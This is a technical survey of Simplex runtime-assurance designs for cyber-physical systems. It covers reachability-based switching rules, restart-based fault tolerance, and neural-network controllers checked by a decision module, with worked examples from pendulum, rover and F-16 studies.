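An offline rule has to cover every state the plant might be in. The table gives Bak and colleagues' figures for their eleven-variable plant, at one microsecond per simulation, and the memory needed to store one bit for each point, recording whether it is recoverable.

| Computing time | Values per variable | Spacing for an angle | Memory at one bit per point |
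|---|---|---|---|
| About an hour | 7 | 51° | 0.25 gigabytes |
| About a day | 10 | 36° | 12.5 gigabytes |
| About a year | 17 | about 20° | 4.3 terabytes |
| 317 million years | 100 | 3.6° | 1.25 billion terabytes |

Even the coarsest of these grids would not fit on a small embedded processor. An Atmel AVR microcontroller, a type Bak's group later ran its algorithms on, has at most a few hundred kilobytes of program memory. A computer a thousand times faster could use a grid with only about 1.9 times as many values per variable, because the eleventh root of 1,000 is about 1.9.

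One way around the storage problem is to describe the region by linear bounds, an approach for which Bak and colleagues cite his master's thesis. Each bound is an inequality such as "distance minus twice the speed is at least one", and the decision module can test a handful of these very quickly. But flat boundaries fit a curved region poorly, so the designer either adds more inequalities or excludes some recoverable states. The designer also still has to find out which states are recoverable.

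Reachability programs leave no gaps between grid points, but their output can be very large. Bak and colleagues give the example of Flow*, which represents each set by polynomials with added error bounds. For a biological model with nine variables, it produced three megabytes of output for ten time steps of 0.001 units each. At that rate, one unit of the model's time would take about 300 megabytes.

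They name accuracy as the other drawback. The states that an over-approximation adds at each step carry over to the next. Over a long horizon, the computed set can grow until it includes unsafe states, even when the fallback could easily recover.

Most of this offline computation covers states the plant will never visit. The 2014 algorithm avoids this by computing the reachable set at runtime, from the plant's current state.

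### Restarting the computer instead of adding hardware

System-level Simplex had the drawback of requiring a separate chip for the trusted parts. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) also notes that the design is difficult to implement on most commodity multicore chips. Researchers at Illinois therefore looked for a way to survive an operating-system crash with one ordinary processor.

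The first designs restarted only the untrusted side after a fault, while the fallback kept running on its own hardware. Abdi and colleagues then put everything on one processor and restarted all of it. Many embedded computers can reboot very quickly, and reloading the software from a clean copy in read-only memory removes whatever the fault corrupted. If the trusted programs can run again before their deadlines, the restart does not affect the plant.

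In each control period, the fallback controller runs first and leaves its command in the actuator's buffer. The untrusted controller runs next, and the decision module runs last, replacing the fallback command only if the untrusted controller's command passes its test. A crash after the first step is harmless because a safe command is already in the buffer.

A crash is dangerous if it happens before the fallback has finished, so the system uses a watchdog timer, a hardware clock that restarts the computer unless a program resets it in time. A small monitoring program resets the clock only if the fallback has finished by the latest time it normally would. If the operating system has crashed, the monitoring program cannot run, so the clock runs out and the computer restarts. After the restart, a program compares each task's scheduled start time with its last completion time, which is stored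 in a small non-volatile memory, and reruns the unfinished tasks.

After a restart, the processor may not have enough time to repeat the lost work. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 1, 2 and 4 units of time and recur every 3, 8 and 22 units. The more frequent tasks can interrupt the less frequent ones. Without a restart, all three meet their deadlines. If the computer restarts just before time 10, all three tasks are unfinished and five units of work are lost, even if the reboot takes no time. For the third task to meet its deadline at time 22, the processor would have to do thirteen units of work in the remaining twelve units of time, so the task misses its deadline.

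If tasks cannot interrupt one another, a restart destroys only one task's work, but an urgent task may have to wait for a long one to finish. Abdi and colleagues derived conditions under which all critical tasks meet their deadlines when tasks can interrupt one another freely, when they cannot, and under two compromises that limit when interruptions can occur.

The guarantee is weaker than the one separate hardware provides. It assumes that a system fault can stop the fallback controller from issuing commands but cannot make it issue a wrong one. It also assumes that the time between faults is always longer than one full cycle of the critical tasks' schedule. A bug that crashed the computer immediately after each restart would break the second assumption. In a system-level Simplex design, the same bug would disable the untrusted controller and leave the fallback in charge.

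*Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi Taghi Abad, 2019), a dissertation supervised by Caccamo, brings these designs together. One version uses a controller that can keep the plant safe if it updates the actuator at least once after every restart. Tests with deliberate faults on an inverted pendulum and a helicopter with three degrees of freedom supported this version's guarantees. The controller is difficult to construct for plants with many variables, but the plant's complexity does not affect the scheduling analysis.

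A further version defends against an attacker who has taken over the whole computer and can interfere with the fallback and the decision module. It interrupts the attacker at intervals to run trusted code, either by restarting from the clean copy or by using a protected area of the processor. The trusted code calculates from the plant's current state how long it can safely wait until the next interruption. If a car is standing four metres from a wall and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 1.5 m/s², an attacker would need about 1.3 seconds of full acceleration to make a crash unavoidable. From one metre away, 0.65 seconds would be enough, so the trusted code would have to regain control within that time. Using the protected area avoids the delay of a restart, which makes this defence practical for faster plants.

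## Computing reachable sets while the system runs, 2014 to 2021

In December 2014, Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson, Marco Caccamo and Lui Sha presented a switching rule that the decision module evaluates while the plant runs. The original design confined the untrusted controller to an ellipsoid in which the fallback controller provably holds the plant. The new rule keeps this ellipsoid but lets the untrusted controller take the plant outside it if a computation shows that the fallback can bring the plant back without violating any limit on the way.

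A longer journal version appeared in 2016. Its full text is in an appendix to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), the final report on a project that Johnson led. Other groups had already run reachability programs on live systems, for example to safeguard medical devices, but those programs were written for offline work and might not finish in time. Bak and his colleagues wrote a program that produces a rough answer quickly and improves it while time remains.

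### Leaving the ellipsoid and coming back

As before, let C(x, t) be the set of states in which the plant can be t seconds after it leaves state x under the untrusted controller, and F(X, t) the corresponding set when the fallback takes over somewhere in X. Let T be the control period and E the ellipsoid. The untrusted controller may drive for one more period if there is some recovery time α for which

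1. C(x, t) contains no unsafe state for 0 ≤ t ≤ T,
2. F(C(x, T), t) contains no unsafe state for 0 ≤ t ≤ α, and
3. F(C(x, T), α) lies entirely inside E.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that all three conditions hold and the fallback takes over at the end of the period, but the plant still reaches an unsafe state. The first condition rules this out during the period, and the second rules it out for the next α seconds. By the third condition, the plant is inside E at the end of those α seconds. E contains no unsafe states and the plant cannot leave it under the fallback, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state, which contradicts the assumption.

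As in the original design, each passed test shows that the fallback can still recover if the next test fails. The decision module can therefore treat an unfinished computation as a failed test without endangering the plant.

The forward rule of the offline methods required the fallback to be safe at every future time, which no program can check by stepping through time. Here the fallback keeps the plant safe indefinitely once it enters the ellipsoid, so the program only has to follow the plant until then, which is often soon. For example, suppose the cart on a two-metre track from the discussion of ellipsoids starts 0.4 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.9 m/s. Its V is 1.77, well outside the ellipse V ≤ 1. With the motor at its limit for the first 0.68 seconds, V falls to 1.11, and it passes 1 about 0.1 seconds later. The cart is then just under 0.8 metres from the centre and has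 violated no limit. Calculating 0.78 seconds of motion is therefore enough to show that the cart is safe indefinitely.

To choose α, the decision module first runs a quick, approximate simulation of the fallback to see when the plant would re-enter the ellipsoid. It then computes the reachable set for 1.2 times as long to allow for over-approximation. If the simulated plant has not returned within four seconds, the module classifies the state as unrecoverable. The simulation does not have to be proven accurate, because the rule accepts any α that satisfies the three conditions. Unsafe commands still fail the test when the guess is poor, although some safe ones may fail too.

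When the plant is well inside the ellipsoid, the module can skip the computation and rely on the old test. It also needs a rule for returning control to the untrusted controller, since switching back and forth between two controllers can destabilize the plant, even when each would keep it stable alone. For the ellipsoid design, the paper recommends using the fallback at least until the plant is back in the inner region where the untrusted controller is allowed to operate.

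### Moving the faces of a box

Existing reachability programs were too large and unpredictable for this job. SpaceEx, a popular program for linear plants, needed at least eight external software libraries, and C2E2 needed at least eleven. Such programs also allocate memory as they run, which makes their running time hard to predict. The new program was written in C, used only the standard library, and did not use recursion or allocate memory during operation.

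The program represents a set of states by a box, which is a minimum and a maximum for each state variable. A box for the four-variable pendulum has eight numbers. The program checks the limits as it goes, so it only has to store the current box, not the whole reachable set.

The method for moving the box forward in time is called mixed face lifting. It comes from Thao Dang's doctoral thesis, *Vérification et synthèse des systèmes hybrides*, completed in Grenoble in 2000. Dang developed face lifting for nonlinear plants, whose equations seldom have closed-form solutions. The method pushes each face of a set outwards at least as fast as any trajectory could cross it, which avoids having to solve the equations. Dang applied it to shapes made of many boxes, while Bak and his colleagues used a single box, which is cruder but much faster.

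The engineer supplies a function that takes any box and returns bounds on how fast each variable can change inside it. For each time step, the program then does the following:

1. On each face of the box, it finds the greatest outward rate of change and multiplies it by the desired time step. The result is a width.
2. It builds a neighbourhood of that width along each face. The neighbourhood lies outside the box if the face is moving outwards and inside if the face is moving inwards. Neighbourhoods overlap at the corners.
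3. It finds the greatest outward rate again, this time over each whole neighbourhood. If the flow in an inward neighbourhood turns out to point outwards somewhere, or if a rate has doubled, the program computes new widths and returns to step 2.
4. It works out the earliest time at which any face could cross its neighbourhood and moves all the faces forward by that amount of time, each at its greatest rate.
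5. It checks the limits on a box that encloses both the old box and the new one, which covers the moments in between.

The neighbourhoods are necessary because the rates on a face apply only at the first instant. An accelerating car, for example, will soon be moving faster than any car in the starting box. A neighbourhood covers the states that a face can pass through during the step, so the greatest rate in it is a valid bound until the face reaches the neighbourhood's far side. The program therefore stops at the first possible crossing and builds new neighbourhoods there.

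The program always finishes the third step, because a face can turn from inward to outward only once and the rates, which have an upper limit, can double only a finite number of times. Bak and colleagues also point out that each advance covers at least half the desired time step, because a rate that had doubled would have triggered a rebuild. For a horizon H and a desired step h, the program therefore needs at most 2H/h advances.

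When the box reaches the horizon, the program checks whether it lies inside the ellipsoid. If all the conditions hold, the computation ends and the untrusted controller may continue. Otherwise, the program halves the desired step and starts again from the plant's current state. If the first step is a tenth of the horizon, the first run takes at most 20 advances, the second 40 and the third 80. Every completed run gives a valid over-approximation, so when the time budget runs out, the module uses the result of the last completed run. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm.

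### A calculation for a tenth of a second

Suppose a car is between 0 and 0.1 metres along a track, its speed is between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s, and its acceleration can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s². Where can it be after 0.1 seconds?

In a single step, the speed can change by at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 m/s, so the neighbourhoods cover speeds from 0.99 to 1.21 m/s. The program assumes that the rear face moves at the lowest of these speeds for the whole step and the front face at the highest:

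- rear: 0 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 metres
- front: 0.1 + 1.21 × 0.1 = 0.221 metres

This is slightly pessimistic, because even the fastest car starts at 1.2 m/s and reaches 1.21 m/s only at the end of the tenth of a second.

With two steps of 0.05 seconds, the program uses a top speed of 1.205 m/s for the first step and 1.21 m/s for the second. The front face moves 0.06025 metres and then 0.0605 metres, ending at 0.22075 metres. The rear face moves at 0.995 m/s and then 0.99 m/s, ending at 0.09925 metres.

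The formula for constant acceleration gives exact distances of 1.0 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0995 metres for the slowest car and 0.1205 metres for the fastest.

| Calculation | Rearmost position (m) | Foremost position (m) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 s | 0.099 | 0.221 |
| Two steps of 0.05 s | 0.09925 | 0.22075 |
| Exact | 0.0995 | 0.2205 |

The error at each end is 0.0005 metres with one step and 0.00025 with two. Each further doubling of the number of steps halves the error and doubles the computation.

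The hand calculation uses one time step where the program would use two. In the program, the front neighbourhood would be 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 metres wide, and a face moving at 1.21 m/s would cross it in 0.0992 seconds. The program would stop there and take a second, very short step to reach 0.1 seconds. The extra step changes the results by less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

### The wrapping effect

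Smaller steps do not remove every error. In the example, the final box contains a car at 0.0995 metres with a speed of 1.21 m/s, which is impossible. A car can reach 1.21 m/s only if it starts at 1.2 and accelerates all the way, by which point it has travelled at least 0.1205 metres. The true set of positions and speeds is slanted, with the faster cars further ahead, so a box around it must include corners that the plant never reaches. The next step starts from the whole box, including those corners. This is called the wrapping effect.

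It does little harm in the car example, because the foremost car is also the fastest and the bounds on position still approach the exact ones. Under a fallback controller it can be much worse. Take the cart on the track again, with the fallback acceleration −x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is its distance from the centre and x₂ its speed. Let r₁ be half the width of the box in position and r₂ half its width in speed. Even with extremely small steps, these half-widths obey

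r₁′ = r₂,  r₂′ = r₁ − r₂.

The term r₁ in the second equation is positive because the program computes the greatest acceleration on the upper speed face, which occurs at the corner where x₁ is smallest. On the front face, it computes the greatest speed. It moves both faces as if each worst case applied throughout, although no single cart follows such a path.

The solution grows roughly as e^(0.618t). If the half-widths start at 1 centimetre for position and 1 centimetre per second for speed, r₁ reaches 2.1 centimetres after one second, 26 centimetres after five and 5.7 metres after ten. Meanwhile, all the real carts settle at the centre of the track. Halving the step doesn't help, because these figures already assume the smallest possible steps.

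The decision module normally starts from a single measured state, so the first box has no width. But each step adds a small error like the one in the car example, and the wrapping effect then enlarges it. Other programs limit this growth by using shapes that can slant or curve, which take longer to compute. Bak and his colleagues accepted the growth because they needed only short horizons, typically a few hundred milliseconds for states slightly outside the ellipsoid. A box calculation alone could not have shown that the cart is safe forever, because the box would eventually be longer than the track.

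### The pendulum study

Bak and his colleagues compared the new rule with the old one on the inverted pendulum that Seto and Sha had analysed in 1999. Its cart had to stay within one metre of the centre and below 1 m/s, and its rod within 15 degrees of vertical. The motor accepted at most 4.95 volts in either direction.

In one of their test states, the cart is 0.1 metres to one side of the centre and moving back across it at 0.85 m/s, with the rod upright and still. The fallback formula gives 6.1 volts, more than the motor accepts, and V is 1.56, so the state is outside the ellipsoid. The old rule would therefore have required the fallback to take over earlier. The new program showed that the pendulum would return to the ellipsoid after 0.73 seconds, even with the voltage capped.

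For the main comparison, they tested a grid of 50,625 states, with 15 values of each variable, and gave the program 20 milliseconds for each state on a laptop. This equals the pendulum's control period. The states fell into four groups:

| Result for the state | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Inside the ellipsoid | 5,473 |
| Outside it, but proved recoverable in 20 ms | 6,753 |
| Recovered only in simulation | 13,541 |
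| Not recovered | 24,858 |

Published descriptions of the gain differ. In the 2014 conference abstract, Bak and colleagues wrote that the usable region was "227% larger" than before, but in the journal abstract they described it as over twice as large. The counts in the Air Force Research Laboratory report show that the second description is right. The percentage is the new region's size divided by the old one's, so 227% means 2.27 times as large, or 127% larger. The paper's text gives this figure for 20 milliseconds, but the counts give (5,473 + 6,753) / 5,473 = 2.23 at 20 milliseconds and reach 2.27 only at 40.

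The counts imply that the program proved less than half of the apparently recoverable states. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method is close to optimal, because it compares the 227% with a best possible figure of 247%, estimated by simulation. Calculated in the same way as the 227%, the region that recovered in simulation is 25,767 / 5,473 = 4.71 times as large as the ellipsoid, or 471%. The 247% probably comes from dividing only the 13,541 states in the third group by 5,473, which gives 2.47.

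Even 471% is not a reliable ceiling, because the simulation very likely counted some states that had already violated one of the pendulum's limits. It counted a state as recoverable if the pendulum eventually settled, and 25,767 states met that test. But the grid extended beyond the limits, to 1.25 metres, 1.2 m/s and 20 degrees, and only about half of its volume, or about 25,300 states, lay within them. No safe switching rule could use a state that violates a limit. The study shows that the new region is more than twice as large as the ellipsoid, but not how much larger it could become.

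The comparison understates the new rule's benefit in one respect. The new rule can test the command that the untrusted controller has issued, so it does not need the old rule's buffer, but Bak and his colleagues compared only the regions from which they could show, with each method, that the fallback would recover.

### Smaller processors

The program first ran on a laptop, but many machines carry much less powerful computers, so Bak and his colleagues moved it to two small boards, which took about two weeks. One was a BeagleBone Black with a 1 GHz ARM processor and a version of Linux adapted for real-time work. The other was an Arduino Yun, on which they used the 8-bit Atmel AVR microcontroller. This chip runs at 16 MHz, has 2.5 kilobytes of working memory and 32 kilobytes for programs, and must do floating-point arithmetic in software because it has no hardware for it. The researchers described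 this as the first demonstration of hybrid reachability in real time on embedded hardware.

The table gives the size of the provably recoverable region as a percentage of the ellipsoid.

| Computing time per state | Laptop | ARM | AVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 209% | 141% | not reported |
| 20 ms | 223% | 170% | not reported |
| 100 ms | 231% | 199% | 100% |
| 1 s | 235% | 227% | 127% |
| 4.5 s | 236% | 232% | 157% |

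The ARM processor was fast enough to be useful for the pendulum, since in 20 milliseconds it computed a region 1.7 times as large as the ellipsoid. It needed about a second to match the laptop's 40-millisecond result. The AVR added no states to the ellipsoid in 100 milliseconds, and even a plain simulation took it hundreds of milliseconds. It could help only with a plant that changes slowly enough for the decision module to wait a second or more. The AVR figures are rougher because they come from a grid with 12 values per variable instead of 15.

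In the laptop column, raising the limit on computing time from 20 milliseconds to six seconds, a factor of 300, enlarged the region by less than 6 per cent. The wrapping effect would produce such a plateau, because smaller steps cannot remove the errors that remain after the step size has been halved many times.

A budget of 20 milliseconds also takes up the whole control period, so the two controllers would have no time to run on the same processor. A designer with only one processor would have to choose a shorter budget. On the laptop, 5 milliseconds would have been enough to double the region.

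### Gaps between the proof and the program

The safety proof assumes that the computed box contains every reachable state, which depends on the function that bounds the rates of change. For a linear plant, the extreme rates in a box occur at its corners, so the pendulum program evaluates all 16 corners and takes the smallest and largest results. With eleven variables, the box would have 2,048 corners, but the program could use the signs of the coefficients to find the corners with the extreme rates.

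The voltage limit complicates this. According to the paper, the program computes the fallback's voltage at each corner, caps it at 4.95 volts and then takes the extremes over the corners as before. But a plant with a capped input is no longer linear, and the extreme can lie between the corners. With the cart at the centre and the rod upright and still, the paper's equations give the cart an acceleration of

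−10.95v + 1.94u,

where v is its speed and u the voltage, equal to 7.2373v up to the cap. At 0.6 m/s the acceleration is 1.85 m/s², and at 0.85 m/s it is 0.30. The greatest value between them is 2.11, at about 0.68 m/s, where the voltage reaches its cap. A box that spans these speeds would therefore grow too slowly if the program looked only at its corners, and it might fail to contain the whole reachable set.

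The error is small when the boxes are small. A simple fix is to also evaluate the points where the edges of the box cross the voltage limit, since the extremes must occur either there or at a corner. The program could instead bound the voltage and the rest of the equation separately, which is more conservative. The three-part switching rule and its proof are unaffected, but the pendulum program as described doesn't fully satisfy their assumptions.

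A second gap is that the ellipsoid is computed from equations that only approximate the motion of a swinging rod. The paper relies on a theorem of Lyapunov's that a nonlinear plant is stable near its set-point if its linear approximation is. The theorem guarantees that some region around the set-point is safe, but not that this region includes the whole ellipsoid. Face lifting does not have this limitation. The paper also applies it to the full nonlinear equations, and the computed set again shrinks as the budget increases from 2 to 6 to 20 milliseconds. A designer could use those equations for the recovery path, but would still need to prove that the pendulum stays in the region it reaches.

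The pendulum's sensors measure only the cart's position and the rod's angle, so the controllers estimate the two speeds from the difference between readings two samples apart. These estimates lag behind the true values. The study started each computation from one exactly known state of the model and did not test the new rule on a physical pendulum. On a real machine, the program could start from a box wide enough to cover the measurement error, but the wider box would make the test reject more commands.

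The project behind the 2018 Air Force Research Laboratory report aimed to extend real-time reachability to swarms of drones, each of which might have its own Simplex system. In the report, Johnson asks what would happen if all the drones switched to their fallbacks at once, and what a fallback for the whole swarm would be. Johnson writes that the project's publications address these questions. The proof for a single plant does not answer them on its own, because its model leaves out other drones unless the designer includes their possible movements as disturbances.

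### Fixing the precision in advance

An anytime algorithm can stop whenever its time runs out, but nobody knows beforehand how precise its answer will be. It also spends much of its time on answers it later discards. If each run takes twice as long as the one before, the last completed run takes only a quarter to a half of the total time. The rest goes to earlier, coarser runs and to a finer run that the deadline may interrupt.

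The 2014 algorithm also makes scheduling difficult. In many safety-critical systems, engineers must show that every task will meet its deadline, so they need an upper bound on each task's running time, called the worst-case execution time. Measuring many runs is not enough, because the bound must hold for every possible input. To calculate it, engineers need to know how many times each loop in the program can repeat. In the 2014 algorithm, the number of repetitions is always finite, but it depends on how many times the program halves the step.

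Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, adapted the algorithm to this kind of scheduling. They showed that a single factor can set both the maximum number of repetitions of the main loop and the precision. The algorithm makes at most 2H/h advances, so if the step h is always a tenth of the horizon H, there are at most 20 advances, however long the horizon is. A program could therefore measure the time left before its deadline, choose the finest precision that is certain to fit and do a single run. It would not be able to refine its answer if that run finished early.

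Lübke and Schupp's two-page paper describes work in progress. The smallest worst-case bound they obtained on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor was 32.861 milliseconds. For a plant that needed similar computation, this would be too long for the pendulum's 20-millisecond control period, but it would fit within the one-tenth-scale car's 50 milliseconds and leave about 17 for the controllers and everything else.

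## Simplex designs for neural network controllers, 2019 to 2025

In the original Simplex design, the decision module disconnected a new control program that drove the plant towards danger, and the program stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This suits a neural network less well than a program with a bug, which an engineer can repair before restarting the program. A network may control the plant well almost everywhere but fail in the few states that its training covered poorly, so it will probably trigger the switching rule repeatedly. If every switch is permanent, one mistake deprives the plant of the network's performance for the rest of the mission. Each switch also identifies a state in which the network needs more training.

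### Returning control to the network

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) kept the Simplex safety argument and the one-period test of each command. It added a rule for returning control to the network and a way to retrain the network while the fallback controller runs.

If the module returned control as soon as the network's command passed this test again, the two controllers might alternate every few periods. Phan and colleagues therefore require a margin, which they define in two ways.

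One rule for returning control to the network uses simulation. Let π be the network, which maps a state to a command, and f the plant model, which maps a state and a command to the next state. From the current state s₀, the module computes s₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀)), s₂ = f(s₁, π(s₁)), and so on for T periods. It returns control if none of the network's commands in the simulation would trigger a switch. In the case studies that used this rule, T was 10.

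The other definition uses distance. The module returns control when the current state is more than ε away from every state in which the network would trigger a switch. (The published formula takes the greatest of these distances where it needs the smallest. As printed, a single dangerous state far away would be enough to satisfy it.)

The margin for returning control to the network can be large. One simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. At full speed it needs another 0.2 metres to stop, and the designers add 0.01 metres because part of an obstacle may protrude between two sensor beams. The fallback therefore takes over if the rover would end a 0.1-second period at full speed within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only at 0.81 metres or more. The extra 0.4 metres allows for five periods at full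 speed straight towards the obstacle.

Safety doesn't depend on the size of the margin, as long as the network's first command after the return also passes the ordinary test. A small margin causes frequent switching, and a large one keeps the fallback running longer than necessary. Phan and colleagues found that their systems were not very sensitive to the exact values of T and ε.

The return rule also allows a simpler fallback, since the fallback no longer has to complete the mission. In one case study, an artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, so the fallback turns the pump off. This protects the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but a patient left on the fallback would get no insulin.

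### Retraining on rejected commands

Phan and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which each command receives a numerical reward and the algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward. On the rover, a command that would trigger a switch receives −20,000 and one that reaches the target receives 10,000. Any other command receives −1 − 20D, where D is the distance to the target in metres, so the network also learns to reach it quickly.

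While the fallback drives, the following happens in every period:

1. The network computes the command that it would issue in the current state, and a training module adds some random noise to explore similar commands.
2. The module uses a model of the plant to predict where this command would lead and calculates the reward. The real plant follows the fallback's command instead.
3. The module adds the state, the command, the predicted next state and the reward to a pool of samples left over from the network's original training.
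4. The learning algorithm updates the network from the pool.

The command that caused the switch goes into the pool with its penalty, although it never reached the plant. The module also collects samples while the network is in control, but updates the network only while the fallback is in control. The network therefore doesn't change between the simulation that justified its return and the next switch. Retraining requires no new safety proof, because the safety argument for Simplex doesn't depend on how the network works.

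Phan and colleagues tested the method by running the rover 10,000 times from random starting points among 12 round obstacles. Its network had already trained for five million steps. The decision module switched to the fallback in 456 runs. The fallback drove for 70,974 periods in total, and each period produced one update. They then tested several versions of the network without a fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points. A run ended if the network issued a command that would have triggered a switch.

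| Version of the network | Would have triggered a switch | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 online updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 online updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 online updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Online training improved the network far more than ordinary training did with 40 times as many updates. Phan and colleagues explain that ordinary training starts from random positions, while online samples come largely from states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings. The network also still failed in eight of 1,000 runs, which is far too often to remove the decision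 module.

In two other case studies, the researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early. On the cart and rod from the 2014 reachability study, the network at first issued an unrecoverable command in 976 of 1,000 test runs. After 4,477 online updates, it issued none. The artificial pancreas improved from 1,000 failures to none. During its retraining, 250 of the first 400 runs triggered a switch and none of the remaining 9,600 did. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 switches, since each switch should have caused at least one update. The rover is the more informative test because these two networks had plenty of room to improve.

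### Whether a network comes to rely on its fallback

A network trained alongside a fallback controller might never learn to avoid danger, because the fallback always does so for it. Phan and colleagues used the pendulum to test two training methods relevant to this concern.

Under the replacement method, the fallback's command replaced every unrecoverable command, both on the plant and in the training sample, and the run continued. Under the penalty method, the network's own command went into the training sample with a negative reward, and the fallback brought the run to a safe end. The researchers trained networks with each method for a million steps, using two learning algorithms, then tested the networks on their own from 1,000 starting points.

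With both algorithms, the networks trained by replacement issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 periods. The networks trained with penalties never issued one. Replacing bad commands with random safe ones, rather than with the fallback's commands, also led to failure in every run.

The worry is therefore justified when the training samples contain only safe commands, because the samples then give no evidence that the network's own choices were bad. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, since the two methods also differed in whether a run continued after a mistake. The experiment also covered only one small plant. But Neural Simplex retrains its networks with penalties, and the rover's network improved in tests run without a fallback.

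### Dropping the proof of the fallback

Neural Simplex still needs a fallback with a known recoverable region. Fallbacks such as braking to a halt or turning off a pump are easy to analyse, but for most nonlinear plants no standard method produces a fallback together with a proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe a second approach to runtime assurance, which makes no assumptions about the fallback and instead checks its planned trajectory during operation.

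*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design of this kind, developed by a Stony Brook University group that by then included Bak. Its decision module checks one finite list of commands, or plan, at a time, rather than relying on a general guarantee that the fallback works. A plan is permanently safe if, under every disturbance the model allows, the plant stays within its limits while it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. For a car, such a plan could be to brake to a halt and stay there.

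The decision module always keeps one permanently safe plan in reserve. In every period:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a plan that begins with this command.
3. The decision module checks whether the new plan is permanently safe. If it is, it replaces the plan in reserve. Otherwise the old plan stays.
4. The module sends the first command of the reserve plan to the plant and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

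Suppose a car can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and each period lasts one second. The car is 8 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and the untrusted controller commands full acceleration. After one second, the car would be 5.5 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. Three seconds of braking would stop it in 4.5 metres. The plan "accelerate, brake, brake, brake, hold" therefore ends with the car at rest one metre from the wall, so the module accepts it, sends the first command and keeps the remaining commands in reserve.

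In the next period, the untrusted controller commands full acceleration again. This would leave the car 2 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, when it needs 8 metres to stop, so no plan that starts with this command can pass. The module rejects whatever plan the fallback produces and applies the first "brake" from the reserve.

The proof is by induction. The designer supplies an initial reserve plan that is permanently safe. Suppose that the reserve plan is permanently safe at the start of some period. The module replaces it only with another plan that has passed the check, so the reserve plan is still permanently safe when the module sends the plan's first command. That command takes the plant to a state within its limits. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from there, because the check covered the plant's entire future under every allowed disturbance. The reserve plan is therefore permanently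 safe at the start of the next period.

This argument holds even if both controllers are wrong at the same time, provided that the check is correct, the model is accurate and the initial plan is safe.

A module that rejected every plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem about when the module doesn't interfere. They showed that the plant always receives the untrusted controller's commands if every such command leaves some permanently safe plan available, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe plan. Real fallbacks will often miss such a plan, which makes the system more conservative but not less safe.

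A conventional fallback reads the sensors in every period and can correct for disturbances such as a gust of wind, but a stored plan is a fixed list of commands. When the plant is subject to disturbances, the reachable set under such a plan can therefore spread with every step, and the plan passes only if the whole set stays within the limits.

### Robots and fighter aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues first tried the design on simulated robots that start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 and have to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by numerical optimisation. The researchers cut the optimisation short to make the controllers unreliable. With seven robots, the fallback produced a plan with crossing paths at step 11, and the reserve plan kept the robots from colliding. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten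 plans, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 apart, above the required distance of 1.7.

The robots' test for permanent safety can miss cases where two robots will come too close together. After the last command, the robots coast in straight lines, and the test requires that no two of these lines cross. Two robots approaching each other on parallel tracks 0.5 apart would pass, although they would come much closer than 1.7. This was unlikely to happen here, because the fallback tries to send all the robots outwards from the centre, but the design is meant to keep the check from relying on the fallback. The module could fix this by calculating the smallest future distance between each pair of robots, which takes one short formula when their velocities are constant.

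In the second case study, the untrusted controller sends groups of F-16s straight across a circle, which would make them collide in the middle. The fallback uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally stored its decisions in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which its developers later compressed into networks. Most analysis of the system covers encounters between only two aircraft. Its commands also rely on aircraft starting to turn at once, but an F-16 has to roll first.

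The table compares the networks on their own with the same networks inside a black-box Simplex system that requires a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced wide detours, while the Simplex system kept the aircraft closer to their direct routes. With 15, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a run with seven aircraft, the researchers reduced the required separation to 1,000 and then 500 feet. They only had to change the distance in the decision module, whereas the original system would have needed new tables and retrained networks.

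The module checked the aircraft's plans by simulating an exact model of the F-16 without wind or sensor errors. The 15 aircraft cleared the separation limit by six inches, so a real system would have to include disturbances in the check or require a larger separation.

### When a check runs out of time

If the check has not finished when the next command is due, the decision module abandons it and takes the command from the reserve plan. As in the 2014 design, an unfinished check counts as a failed one, so the induction still holds. The untrusted controller can resume control as soon as a later check finishes in time. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest setting a time limit for the controllers, in case one gets stuck in a loop, and running them on separate hardware, as in system-level Simplex.

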